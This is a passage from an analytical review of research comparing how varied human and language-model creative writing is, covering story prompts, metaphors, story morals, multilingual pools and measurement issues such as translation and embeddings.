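A human figure below 50 per cent thus suggests that people are more varied than the model, and by more than the separation between them. The high figures for models say less. A model's two stories will usually be closer to each other than to a human one whenever D_M < D_H + d², which is true even if people and the model are equally varied, as long as their typical stories differ. (This reasoning is approximate, because the judges pick winners and do not report distances.)

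It also explains why the human figure changed so much when Thennal D K and Hatzel used different groups of models. The table gives the results with GPT-5 as the judge, counting only the judgements in which it was most confident.

| Models in the comparison | How often the other human story was closer to a human reference |
|---|---|
| Four large recent models | 6.8% |
| Mid-sized models | 21.6% |
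| Three versions of OLMo 3 7B | 50.0% |

Every row uses the same 88 human stories, so a change in human diversity cannot explain the sevenfold difference between the first row and the last. If D_H is 0.50, D_M is 0.20 and d² is 0.10, the average distance between a human story and a model story is 0.40, and a human story will usually be closer to the model's story than to another person's. If d² is 0.30 instead, that average distance is 0.50, the same as between two human stories, although neither group's diversity has changed. Thennal D K and Hatzel give a similar explanation. They think large models write something like an average human story, which is fairly close to every individual human story, while OLMo's stories are unlike human ones. If so, even the 50 per cent in the last row implies that people are more varied than OLMo.

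Attempts to make the models more varied had little effect. Raising the temperature noticeably affected only the version of OLMo with the least post-training. In another attempt, each model was given all the earlier stories by its group and had to write one as different as possible. Model stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones. In the test with eight colleagues, by contrast, models were about as varied as people once they were given their own earlier answers. Avoiding a horse name that has already been used is probably easier than avoiding a habitual kind of plot.

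### Who replies to a prompt on a forum

Members of a writing forum choose which prompts to answer. Someone with no idea for a story about a parachute can skip that prompt, whereas a paid participant has to write something and a model always does. Suppose 1,000 members see the prompt, and 900 of them would write the obvious plot if they had to answer. If only the other 100 reply, none of the stories on the forum will have the obvious plot. In a study that made all 1,000 write, two stories picked at random would both have it 81 per cent of the time.

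Self-selection can also reduce the diversity of a sample. People who reply to a prompt about a haunted lighthouse probably like ghost stories, and may have read the same ones. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning prompts to some forum members and comparing their stories with those of members who chose the same prompts.

Thennal D K and Hatzel further limited the stories to those with 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes, the forum's votes of approval. Voters may reward surprising stories, which would increase variety, or a familiar style of twist, which would reduce it. A third filter, which required the two stories for each prompt to appear within 15 minutes of each other, is more clearly helpful. It gave the second writer little chance to read the first story and avoid repeating it.

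The stories date from 2014 to 2024, and the models may have seen many of them in training. Here, unlike in most studies, this could affect the human figure, because a model that had memorised the reference story would write a closer match to it than the other human story. Thennal D K and Hatzel argue that memorisation would make human and model stories resemble each other, which they did not find. Their results for model references support this. If a model had copied a human story, that story should often be the closest match to the copy, but GPT-5 almost never chose a human story over another model's. Some of the latest human stories could also have involved a chatbot, but that would have made the finding less likely.

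### Plot elements that recur

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) asked in *Echoes in AI* whether models repeat plot elements across stories that look inventive in any one of them. In one example, GPT-4 continued a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

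The main test used 100 human texts, half of them stories from r/WritingPrompts and half Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings. Xu and colleagues cut each story into short segments. At each point in the story, they had the model write 20 alternative continuations from there, and GPT-4 checked whether a later segment's plot appeared in them. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from point *j* that repeat segment *i*, the segment's score is

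SGᵢ = Σ λʲ(−ln *p*ᵢⱼ) / Σ λʲ, summed over all points *j* before *i*

With λ set at 0.9, repetitions count for more when the model had seen less of the story. If half of the continuations repeat a segment, −ln *p* is 0.69, and if one in 20 does, it is 3.0. For segments that no continuation repeats, it appears to be 13.82, the value for a probability of one in a million. Twenty continuations can't show that a segment is that rare, so the score depends heavily on how many segments are never repeated.

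Human texts scored much higher than the models' stories in both halves of the sample, and more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's. When GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-3 wrote the alternatives to LLaMA-3's stories, the stories' scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, so the two models tend to use many of the same plot elements. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of how surprising each segment was.

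The human comparison is weaker than it may seem from these numbers, because Xu and colleagues compared the human stories only with model continuations, not with other human stories. If all 50 Reddit authors had answered one prompt with the same strange ending, each story would still have scored highly as long as the models didn't use that ending. The test therefore shows that models repeat themselves and that human plots are unusual for a model, but not how varied the human plots are as a group. Measuring that in the Kafka example would require asking 100 people to continue the story, and most of them might also have the policeman give directions.

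The television half of the sample is closer to professional work, since scriptwriters are paid to invent plots. However, the texts are other people's summaries of the scripts, and the television and Reddit texts had different prompts. Comparing the two would therefore not show whether professionals' writing is more varied than hobbyists'.

### Professional fiction

Most studies of professional writers measure the quality or originality of individual texts. In an influential early study, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues counted writers as experts if they had published in a recognised venue. Expert writers then used a test adapted from the psychology of creativity to rate the published stories and stories by models of the time, and found the models' stories less creative. The study left out amateurs, partly because the line between amateur and expert is unclear and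 partly because more stories would have cost more to evaluate. It therefore can't show whether the models wrote less creatively than people in general or only less creatively than published authors.

Two later studies, which Thennal D K and Hatzel summarise, suggest that the choice of human writers matters for originality. Both score a text by how many of its short word sequences are new. Lu and colleagues (2025) compared models with professional authors, who scored 66.2 per cent higher. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models trained further after the base stage scored higher than the average human. The measures are not identical, but the results are consistent with models falling between ordinary people and professionals. Neither result concerns how much one writer's texts differ from another's.

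Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured how predictable stories are, which is again a property of individual texts. Each of 28 models generated the next sentence of a story from its beginning, then calculated how likely its own sentence and the writer's actual one were. By a standard measure of surprise, the writers' sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models'.

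Sui compared language models with two groups of skilled writers, authors published in *The New Yorker* and participants in writing workshops, and reports a notably wider gap for the magazine's authors. In most of the figures, though, the choice of group makes little difference. One of the main measures is how strongly the earlier story predicts the next sentence. On this measure, the gap for a mid-sized OLMo model was 1.68 with the magazine's authors and 1.59 with the workshop writers. On the simplest measure of surprise, the same model's gap was very slightly wider with the workshop writers.

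Sui counts the workshop writers as professionals, but *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same stories, treats them as non-professionals. It groups their work as "common fiction" with stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. There is a case for either label, since the 28 writers were recruited and spent several weeks drafting and revising their stories.

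The table shows how the three groups' stories compare before any model is involved.

| Human writers | Stories | Unevenness of theme | Share of tense or surprising sentences | Position on style scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3,023 | 0.105 | 41.0% | 0.22 |
| Workshop writers | 230 | 0.098 | 26.5% | −2.07 |
| StoryStar users | 100 | 0.110 | 23.2% | −1.99 |

A story's theme is more uneven when it stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another. The magazine's stories are much more emotionally charged and more literary in style than the others, but their themes are slightly less uneven than those on StoryStar. All three columns of results describe what happens inside a story or where a group lies on a scale, not how much the stories in a group differ from one another.

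Li, Zhu and colleagues then gave the first 40 to 90 per cent of each story to a mid-sized OLMo model and compared the model's ending with the human one. They repeated this with four versions of the model from successive stages of training. For the magazine's stories, unevenness of theme fell from 0.105 in the human endings to 0.096 with the base model and 0.089 after the first stage of further training. Variation in style *between* stories, a form of collective diversity, also shrank as training continued. The overall gap between people and the model was largest for the magazine's authors.

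That larger gap doesn't establish that professionals are more varied than hobbyists. It partly reflects how much the magazine's style differs from the model's usual style, and writers can differ greatly from a model while closely resembling each other. The magazine's stories also span 1945 to 2019, so some of their variety may come from changes in the language. But an editor's taste probably makes them more alike than the stories the magazine rejected.

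The differences between the groups may matter more than the ranking. By the mixing formula, a pool of magazine authors and hobby writers gains diversity because their typical styles differ. When the final version of the model continued the three kinds of story from the writers' own openings, the stylistic differences between the kinds were over 90 per cent smaller than in the human originals.

No published study appears to have given professional and lay writers the same prompts and measured how varied each group's stories were, so it is still unclear whether skill changes collective diversity. Such a study would need one story per person, equal time and pay, and prompts that the writers did not choose.

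Some indirect evidence suggests that less skill can increase diversity. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories pass through six stages, from a plan to a second revision, with a different person or a model at each stage. The participants were not selected as expert writers. Stories made entirely by people were more varied than those made entirely by models, but other non-experts rated them as less creative. When models wrote the stories and people did only the revisions, diversity rose and creativity fell. Unskilled editing may make stories more varied by making them worse. Professionals might make fewer such changes, so as a group they could look less varied.

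By contrast, when a person wrote only the plan and a model wrote and revised the story, diversity rose and the stories were as creative as those made entirely by models. If this holds for other kinds of writer, collective diversity may depend more on who has the idea than on who writes the sentences, and a professional's skill with sentences might add little to it. Testing professionals as planners would show whether their ideas are more varied too.

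### Actors, entrepreneurs and crowd workers

Psychologists have compared professional groups directly on word association. *Forward Flow* (Gray, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test in which each word a person gives follows from the one before. The person's score is the average distance in meaning between each word and all the earlier ones. The instructions did not ask participants to be creative. Wenger and Kenett later gave the test to crowd workers and models.

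| Higher-scoring group | Score | Comparison group | Score | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional actors | 0.83 | Mechanical Turk workers | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Professional actors | 0.83 | Amateur actors | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Students in acting and playwriting classes | 0.79 | Students in a theatre history class | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Entrepreneurs | 0.81 | Accountants | 0.79 | 0.43 |

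The second row comes closest to a comparison of professionals and hobbyists. The amateur actors scored no higher than the crowd workers, so an interest in acting does not seem to be enough for a higher score. Yet the professionals and amateurs did equally well when judges rated the creativity of their answers to other tasks. The scores can't show whether a career in acting changes how people associate words, or whether people who already make distant associations are more likely to succeed as actors.

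Rossiter (2020) objected in *Forward Flow-An Alternative Interpretation* that the test's chains of associations do not meet the requirements of an originality test, which should ask for several responses to each item. Kenett, Anderson and colleagues replied in *Clarifying what forward flow is (and isn't)* that Rossiter had misunderstood their aim and approach. Gray and colleagues themselves warn that people can raise their scores by deliberately writing random words, a problem the DAT shares.

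*Deep Associations, High Creativity* used these data and found that the four leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, matched ordinary Americans but not actors. Human scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, compared with 0.69 to 0.83 for all the models tested. Part of the wider human range may be due to carelessness. Gray and colleagues had excluded 62 of the 581 people in the general sample for reasons such as unusable words or unfinished surveys, but the later comparison used all the human data without further cleaning. If the lowest scores came from people who weren't trying, removing them would raise the human average and might put ordinary people slightly ahead of the models.

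These all measure individual originality. But the original data are public, and the actors and crowd workers took part in the same study, so anyone could calculate the distances between different people's lists, separately for each starting word, to find out whether the actors were also more varied as a group. This would be an easy first test of professionals against lay people on one task, though it would not show whether the result also holds for stories.

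### Research ideas from experts

Experts outside the arts also produce open-ended answers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', so the model scored higher on individual originality even when the human pool consisted of specialists.

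The model repeated itself heavily, however. Of the roughly 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, only about 200 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The study can't show that the experts were more varied, because it had only 49 human ideas across seven topics, or about seven per topic. If a model drew seven ideas at random from 200 equally common ones, all seven would be different about nine times in ten. Some of the model's ideas were surely more common than others, which would make repeats more likely, but a sample of seven could still easily miss the repetition found among 4,000. A fair comparison would need many more experts on each topic, and the same number of ideas from the experts and the model.

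## Speakers of other languages and people from other cultures

Nearly all the people in the comparisons so far answered in English, and most of them probably lived in North America or Europe. According to the mixing formula, adding speakers of other languages raises a pool's diversity by an amount that depends on *d*², the squared distance between the groups' typical answers. The effects researchers have measured so far are small, although people who grew up in different societies know different stories, foods and sayings, which might suggest a large *d*².

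The effect probably depends on which languages are added. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared word meanings in 81 languages, using two programs trained on text in many languages. Meanings differed more between distantly related languages in all four areas of vocabulary tested. Geographical distance had a consistent effect only on social and cultural words. If people's answers follow the same pattern, adding Korean speakers to a group of Spanish speakers would increase diversity more than adding Italian speakers. But these results describe how programs represent words, and people who use words slightly differently may still think of the same metaphor.

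### Native and non-native writers of English

The metaphor experiment by Dong and Yakura gives the most direct evidence, because two groups of people did the same task in the same week for the same pay. They recruited 644 writers through Prolific in March 2026. The 318 L1 writers spoke English as their only native language, were born in a mainly English-speaking country and still lived in one. The 326 L2 writers had 34 native languages between them, most often Arabic (15 per cent), Portuguese (13 per cent), Italian (11 per cent), Polish (10 per cent) and Spanish (9 per cent).

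Each person wrote metaphors for four experiences: their most boring class, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or television show they had seen, and the messiest room they had lived in. They completed the phrase "It feels like" and added a short explanation. The instructions were to make novel comparisons and avoid clichés. About 105 L1 writers and 98 L2 writers worked without AI, and the others had help from GPT-4o.

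Dong and Yakura measured diversity by calculating the cosine similarity between each metaphor's embedding and the average embedding of all the other metaphors on that topic in the same condition. A lower average similarity means the metaphors are more varied. Without AI, the average similarity was 0.421 for L1 writers and 0.398 for L2 writers.

This measure could mislead if one group were much larger. The average embedding includes both groups, so a large group pulls it towards its own typical metaphor, and members of a small group can look unusual even if they all write the same thing. With groups of equal size, the problem disappears. If μ_A and μ_B are the two groups' means, the mean of the whole pool is μ = (μ_A + μ_B) / 2, and the difference between the groups' average similarities to it is

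(μ_A − μ_B) · μ / |μ| = (|μ_A|² − |μ_B|²) / (2|μ|) = (D_B − D_A) / (2|μ|)

The group with the lower similarity therefore has more diversity within it. The two unaided groups were nearly equal in size and |μ| was about 0.41, so the L2 writers' diversity, *D*, was about 0.02 higher than the other group's. The whole unaided pool has a *D* of about 0.83.

Dong and Yakura tested the difference with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

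similarity = b₀ + b₁(AI ideas) + b₂(AI explanation) + b₃(L2) + b₄(AI ideas × L2) + b₅(AI explanation × L2) + writer + topic + error

Here b₃ is the difference between L2 and L1 writers who worked without AI. The estimate was −0.022 (95 per cent interval −0.043 to −0.002, p = 0.034). The writer term is there because someone with unusual ideas will tend to score low on all four metaphors. A simpler comparison gives a p-value of 0.003, probably because it treats those four metaphors as independent. The researchers preregistered the comparison, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the interval nearly reaches zero. When they included the explanations in the embeddings, the estimate was similar (−0.020) but no longer statistically significant.

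The difference, about 0.18 standard deviations, is also small compared with the variation among metaphors, so nobody could reliably guess from a metaphor's score whether its writer was a native speaker.

This result could arise because the L2 group mixes people from many language communities, and differences between those communities add to its diversity. Writing in a second language may also itself produce less conventional phrases. Studying L2 writers who all speak Italian as their first language would help to separate these explanations, because it would remove the mixture of communities. This experiment is too small for that test, with about three unaided L2 writers per language on average. Kendro and colleagues compared essays and found no significant difference in how varied L1 and L2 writers' vocabulary was.

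The L2 writers' extra diversity did not come from worse metaphors. On scales from 0 to 100, raters scored the L2 metaphors 2.4 points higher on novelty and surprise and 1.2 points lower on aptness and explanation, but neither difference was statistically significant. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar lack of contrast between two earlier studies of individual originality, one of native English speakers and one of non-native speakers. In both, an automatic scoring program rated models above people.

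When GPT-4o suggested the ideas, the two groups' averages were almost equal, at 0.457 for L1 writers and 0.451 for L2 writers, but the change in the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.284). *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha that gives some support to the idea that AI reduces such differences. Indian and American participants wrote about cultural topics, and the similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when a model suggested words, mostly because the Indian writers moved towards American style. Undetected chatbot use could therefore hide real differences between human samples.

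L2 writers with AI help could also choose which language to use with the model, and 84 of 228 chose their native one. Their metaphors, translated into English by the model, were the most varied, with an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for L2 writers who used English and 0.442 for L1 writers with AI help. Dong and Yakura treat this comparison as exploratory. People who prefer their native language may differ from the others in education or country, and only randomly assigning languages could rule that out. No one in the experiment wrote without AI in a native language other than English, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

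### Simulated versions of the same people

Dong and Yakura then tried to reproduce the human pool with models. For each writer, they gave a model a description that included the person's age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, politics and use of AI, and asked it for the same four metaphors. They did this with GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, the last of which has more multilingual training data. In another version, some of the simulated L2 writers answered in their native languages and translated their answers into English.

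Their figures give the average similarity to the mean, whereas most other studies report the average similarity between pairs of answers. In a large pool, the first is about |μ| and the second about |μ|², so squaring their figures gives a good approximation of the pairwise average. The last column of the table uses this conversion to estimate rho relative to the unaided human pool.

| Pool | Average similarity to the rest of the pool | Approximate rho |
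|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.41 | 1 |
| People with AI-supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with native languages | 0.528 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English only | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-27b, English only | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, with native languages | 0.606 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini, English only | 0.698 | 0.62 |

Every simulated pool in the table is less varied than every human pool. The preprint reports that Claude's English-only pool has 75.3 per cent of the diversity of the unaided human pool, a figure apparently calculated by subtracting the similarities from 1 without squaring them. On the pairwise scale, the figure is about 83 per cent, so the gap remains but is smaller.

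The choice of human pool matters much less here than the choice between people and models. The gap between L1 and L2 writers is 0.024, about a fifth of the 0.118 gap between the unaided human pool (0.528) and the best native-language simulation (0.41). If L1 and L2 writers' typical metaphors are close together, comparing the best simulation only with L1 writers gives a rho of about 0.88, and only with L2 writers about 0.86.

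Raising the temperature made the models more varied until the similarity figure levelled off at about 0.50, still 0.04 above the least varied human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest setting, 2.0, became more varied than that, by producing the gibberish mentioned earlier. More than a quarter of those answers also failed to follow the required format. The human metaphors were both varied and fluent, with fluency measured by how well GPT-2, a much older language model, could predict their wording.

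Some of Dong and Yakura's choices favoured people, although they describe these tests as favouring the models. All four prompts ask about personal memories. Asked about a boring class, a real person remembers a particular classroom and teacher, while the model receives only a short list of demographic facts. A prompt about time or money would depend less on such memories. The methods section also implies that the model answered in a native language only when simulating the 84 people who had done so themselves. If so, most of the simulated L2 writers still worked in English, and their responses might have been more varied if all of them had used their native languages.

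The models also answered without seeing their earlier metaphors. In the test with eight colleagues, showing models their previous answers almost closed the gap. Descriptions of people can also work better on other tasks. Azad and Baten used personality profiles to bring two models close to parity with people on slogans.

The L2 group is a fairly weak test of what people from other cultures would add. The experiment covers one short task, and all the final texts are in English. Sixty-six per cent of the writers were white, and all of them used Prolific and could write in English. A Polish crowd worker who writes good English may have more in common with a British one than with a Polish farmer.

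### Story morals in fourteen languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) let people read and write in languages other than English. They asked for the moral of a story, which can have more than one reasonable answer. For example, one reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that people with plenty should share.

Wu and Piper machine-translated Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Ten of the languages are European in origin, and the others are Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean. For each story in each language, three Prolific workers each wrote a moral, for a total of 588 people. Each worker had to be fluent in the language and live in a matching region.

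The morals that two people wrote for a story had an average similarity of 0.429 if they read it in the same language and about 0.418 if they read it in different languages. The paper gives the p-value for this difference as 0.054 in the text and 0.005 in a table, but the difference is about 0.01 in both.

This is enough to estimate how much the 14 languages add. If *d*² is the average squared distance between two language groups, then

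*d*² = 2D_AB − D_A − D_B = 2 × 0.582 − 0.571 − 0.571 = 0.022

For every pair of groups, the mixing formula adds *d*² times the product of the two groups' shares. Fourteen groups of equal size form 91 pairs, and each group's share is 1/14, so with *d*² at 0.022 the total addition is 91/196 × 0.022, or about 0.01. The whole pool then has a diversity of 0.581, compared with 0.571 for an average single-language group, so a pool from one language would have about 98 per cent of the diversity of the pool from all 14.

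Cultures may differ more in general than this estimate suggests. Wu and Piper used only one story per country, and all the readers of a story worked from the same summary, which fixes its events and much of its emphasis. They also recruited everyone from the same platform. Asking for a metaphor about time leaves much more room for local habits than asking for an interpretation of a given plot. Still, the estimate shows that a pool covering many languages can be hardly more varied than a pool covering one.

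Wu and Piper then asked seven models to give a moral for each story in each language. They told each model to answer as a native speaker who had grown up in the relevant country. The table compares morals for the same story in different languages.

| Source of the morals | Average similarity across languages | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.418 | 1 |
| Aya 8B | 0.541 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.559 | 0.76 |
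| Aya 35B | 0.561 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.571 | 0.74 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.584 | 0.71 |
| Phi3 3.8B | 0.587 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.677 | 0.55 |

The main text mentions two small models that were more varied than people across languages, but the detailed results above don't include any such model. Even if a small model does score higher than people, its score may not reflect cultural knowledge. One of Phi3's morals for a Dutch detective story began "Sweetness attracts the enemy", which has no obvious connection with the plot. GPT-4o's morals for that story made sense, but 12 of the 14 mentioned justice. People's morals included warnings that even experienced people make mistakes and that some truths are better left untold.

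Wu and Piper interpret the gap as a loss of cultural variation, but their human results suggest that most of the variety missing from the models' morals is probably variety between individuals. Two people who share a language differ almost as much as two people who don't. Wu and Piper collected only one moral per model for each story and language. If they had collected ten, they could have compared a model's variation within a language to its variation between languages, as they did for people.

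The models and the people also received different instructions. Wu and Piper told the models to express values that were "important and widely accepted" in the relevant culture, while people were asked for the story's central lesson. A model told to give a widely accepted lesson will presumably avoid an eccentric one, so this instruction may explain part of the gap. Prompting in the language of the story made Gemini's morals more varied across languages but GPT-4o's less varied.

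Wu and Piper also replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals with new ones because the originals closely resembled model answers. Screening by content can make people look more varied than they are, but the problem seems minor here. When the researchers put the removed morals back, the differences between people and models kept their direction and remained statistically significant.

In a second survey, people from the same language groups made 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, including those with morals from their own culture. When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture, but they cared far more that the moral belonged to the right story.

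This may be because GPT-4o's morals tended to express values that most people accept. Wu and Piper had two models label all the morals using ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Common values such as security and benevolence appeared more often in the models' morals than in people's, and rarer ones such as power and pleasure appeared less often. When GPT-4o did the labelling, 36 per cent of the human morals fitted none of the ten values, compared with 3 per cent of the models' morals. A widely accepted moral is likely to win a vote between two options, but 14 such morals will probably be similar to one another.

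### The same proverb in different languages

*Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompting a model in several languages would recover differences between cultures, using 414 proverbs in 15 languages. The test relies on the fact that proverbs in different languages often teach the same lesson with different images. For example, the study pairs an Arabic proverb, which warns that someone who does not know a falcon will roast it, with the English saying about missing the water only when the well runs dry.

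Four models with public weights (Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3) wrote roughly 13,000 short stories, some from the original proverb and others from a version in another language. The average similarity between different models' stories ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Changing the language made little difference to these figures.

The plots did change, however. Given the English proverb "Ignorance is bliss", a model wrote about an entrepreneur who discovers hidden risks in an AI system, but given a translated version, it wrote about a traditional artist who learns new techniques. Alshaalan and colleagues examined 500 pairs of stories with a similarity of at least 0.85 and found that 96 per cent differed in which characters took action. They had chosen the pairs partly for such differences, so this figure doesn't apply to the whole collection. The pairs do show that an embedding can place two stories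 close together even when a reader would consider their plots quite different.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether models vary less across languages than people do. Stories that Arabic and English speakers wrote about the same proverb might also have very similar embeddings, since the proverb determines the lesson. The study's figures aren't directly comparable with Wu and Piper's either, because longer texts on a fixed theme share more content than one-sentence morals. Rathore also cites a models-only study by Rettberg and Wigers, who had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which the main character settles a small local conflict by returning to tradition.

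### Creativity tests in several countries

The largest source of human answers from many countries is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In 2022 it included a test of creative thinking for the first time, and 64 countries and economies took part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA, later had some of the answers scored again. It reports that over 100 judges scored nearly 38,000 answers by 14,830 students from 16 combinations of country and language.

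The OECD's *Seven questions about creativity and creative thinking* reports that ideas varied more between cultures on a hard scientific problem than on an easier social one. This suggests that *d*² depends on the task as well as the people. But students were much more likely to ignore the conditions of the harder task. If the share who did so differed between countries, some of the apparent cultural variation would be noise from off-task answers. Students with fairly common ideas also scored higher for overall quality than students with rare ones.

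PISA also shows that a person's originality score can depend on who else is in the sample. The OECD counts an answer as original if relatively few other students gave the same idea. A use for a bottle that everyone in one country knows could therefore count as original in a mixed international sample but not in that country's own sample. A model's score under this method would also change with the students it was compared with.

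These answers would make a good human pool for a comparison with models, though no such comparison seems to have been published. The students took the test in 2022, when few of them could have used a chatbot, and they had not volunteered for a creativity study. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) is a smaller resource that used the same set of tasks, including the AUT, in four data sets that differ only in language. Researchers could use data like these to calculate the diversity of each language group and the distance between groups, then apply the mixing formula directly.

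Studies of people with little contact with online platforms are even rarer. Köster, Yovsi and Kärtner (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Generation of Novel Ideas in Middle Childhood*, gave the AUT in person to 29 children aged eight or nine in Münster, a German city, and 29 of the same age in Banten, a farming village in Cameroon. An experimenter handed them a piece of string, a cup, a shoe, a stone and a button in turn, and encouraged them to continue until they ran out of ideas.

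The German children had more ideas, including more that no other child mentioned. The two groups named similar numbers of conventional uses, but the German children named more uses that involved play, fantasy or making something new. The researchers connect this with upbringing, because parents in Münster encourage children to make their own choices, while those in Banten put more weight on obedience and responsibility.

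Banten had fewer unique ideas than Münster, but the published counts can't settle whether its children's ideas were less diverse, because children who give more ideas have more chances to give a unique one. The number of ideas and the number of unique ideas correlated at 0.93 in Münster and 0.88 in Banten. Rarefaction would correct for this. If the result still favoured Münster, as it might, it would count against the argument that a narrow Western pool gives a lower bound on human diversity.

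The children in Banten may also have been less used to an adult who asks for silly ideas and praises all of them. Köster and colleagues chose familiar objects and tested the children at school, which helps, but the test is still a Western game. The sample of 58 children also can't represent adults in the two countries.

No published study appears to have compared the collective diversity of models with that of non-Western people recruited offline. Even a small study would be useful. Two hundred adults from a rural area could each answer three or four prompts aloud in their own language, and a matched group from a crowd platform in the same country could do the same. Comparing the two groups would separate the effects of platform and country, which existing studies combine.

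### What translation removes and adds

To compare answers in different languages, researchers need to put them on a common scale. *S-DAT* (2025), which describes a multilingual version of a creativity test, gives the options of translating everything into English or using an embedding program trained on many languages. Either option can change the measured diversity.

Translation can remove differences between ideas. German speakers call a memory aid an *Eselsbrücke*, or "donkey bridge". If someone uses the word in a metaphor and the translator writes "memory aid", the answer loses the image and looks like any English speaker's. A single translator, human or machine, will also give everyone's answers some of the same phrasing. Dong and Yakura make a similar point about their own data, so they regard the advantage they found for native-language writing as a cautious estimate.

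A literal translation has the opposite effect. An English-speaking judge may find "donkey bridge" very original, although it is a common expression in German. Its embedding will probably also lie far from those of the other answers. Measured individual originality and collective diversity would then both rise without any new idea from the writer. Translation errors affect diversity in the same way as careless answers, since a mistranslated sentence may resemble nothing else in the pool.

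Translating material before the task can also distort comparisons between languages. In Wu and Piper's study, most people read a translated summary, so readers in different languages saw slightly different texts. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of reading the original on how similar the morals people drew from the stories were. The test was weak, because only one of the 14 versions of each story was an original. Their table shows the effect rounded to zero, but the other figures in the same row imply about −0.026, with an interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.02. An effect of that size would be more than twice the difference they found between languages. Translation could therefore account for all of the apparent cultural variation, or could be hiding a larger amount.

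Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o correct the grammar of the morals people wrote and, for one of the three embedding programs, translate them into English. They told it to change as little as possible. If it still moved the wording towards its own style, the human morals would look more uniform and more like the models', so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

Embedding the original text avoids these changes, but the program may then place two sentences far apart partly because they are in different languages. *S-DAT* warns about German compounds and Japanese script in particular, because a program splits text into short pieces before it calculates an embedding, and a poor split distorts the result. Suppose that two equally large groups have the same ideas in the same proportions, but that their languages alone produce a *d*² of 0.14. The mixing formula would give the combined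 pool 0.035 of extra diversity, all of it due to language.

Rathore's main experiment shows how large such an error might be. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 texts in the style of three Indian traditions, and a program measured their similarity to English translations of authentic works. With English prompts, the average similarity was 0.73 for the Rajasthani epic and 0.67 for Bengali folk tales. With Hindi and Bengali prompts, it fell to 0.47 and 0.39 respectively. Rathore acknowledges that the method plausibly exaggerates the drop, because it compared Hindi and Bengali texts with English translations, using an embedding program trained mainly on English and other widely used languages. The models may also know less about the traditions in Hindi and Bengali.

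A simple check would be to translate half of one set of human answers into another language and measure the pool's diversity before and after. Any rise would come from the translation or the embedding, because the ideas would be unchanged. Researchers can also put every answer through the same amount of translation, as Wu and Piper did in their preference survey. They translated each moral into another language and then into the reader's, so that morals originally written in the reader's language had no advantage in fluency. In a diversity study, this procedure would remove some real differences from both L1 and L2 answers.

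## Who or what decides that two answers differ

Before anyone can measure how varied a pool of answers is, a judge has to decide which answers express the same idea. Two judges can give the same people's answers different diversity scores. A judge's errors also depend on how people write, so they raise the scores of some human pools more than others.

### One idea in different words

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example from a study in which Prolific workers and GPT-4o proposed fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day to strengthen the body, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, listing apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. These two ideas had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Two of the model's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had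 a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and a companion app.

Deng and colleagues treat both figures as errors. The first is clearly an error, because the two people gave nearly the same advice. The second is more debatable, since two pieces of exercise equipment with the same sensors and the same kind of app have a lot in common.

A simple model shows what wording can do to a whole pool. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of one part for the idea and another for the wording, and that the two parts vary independently. The measured diversity is then also a sum:

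D = D_ideas + D_wording

In the invented figures below, the model and all three human pools have equally varied ideas. Differences in wording add only 0.05 to the model's measured diversity, bringing it to 0.35.

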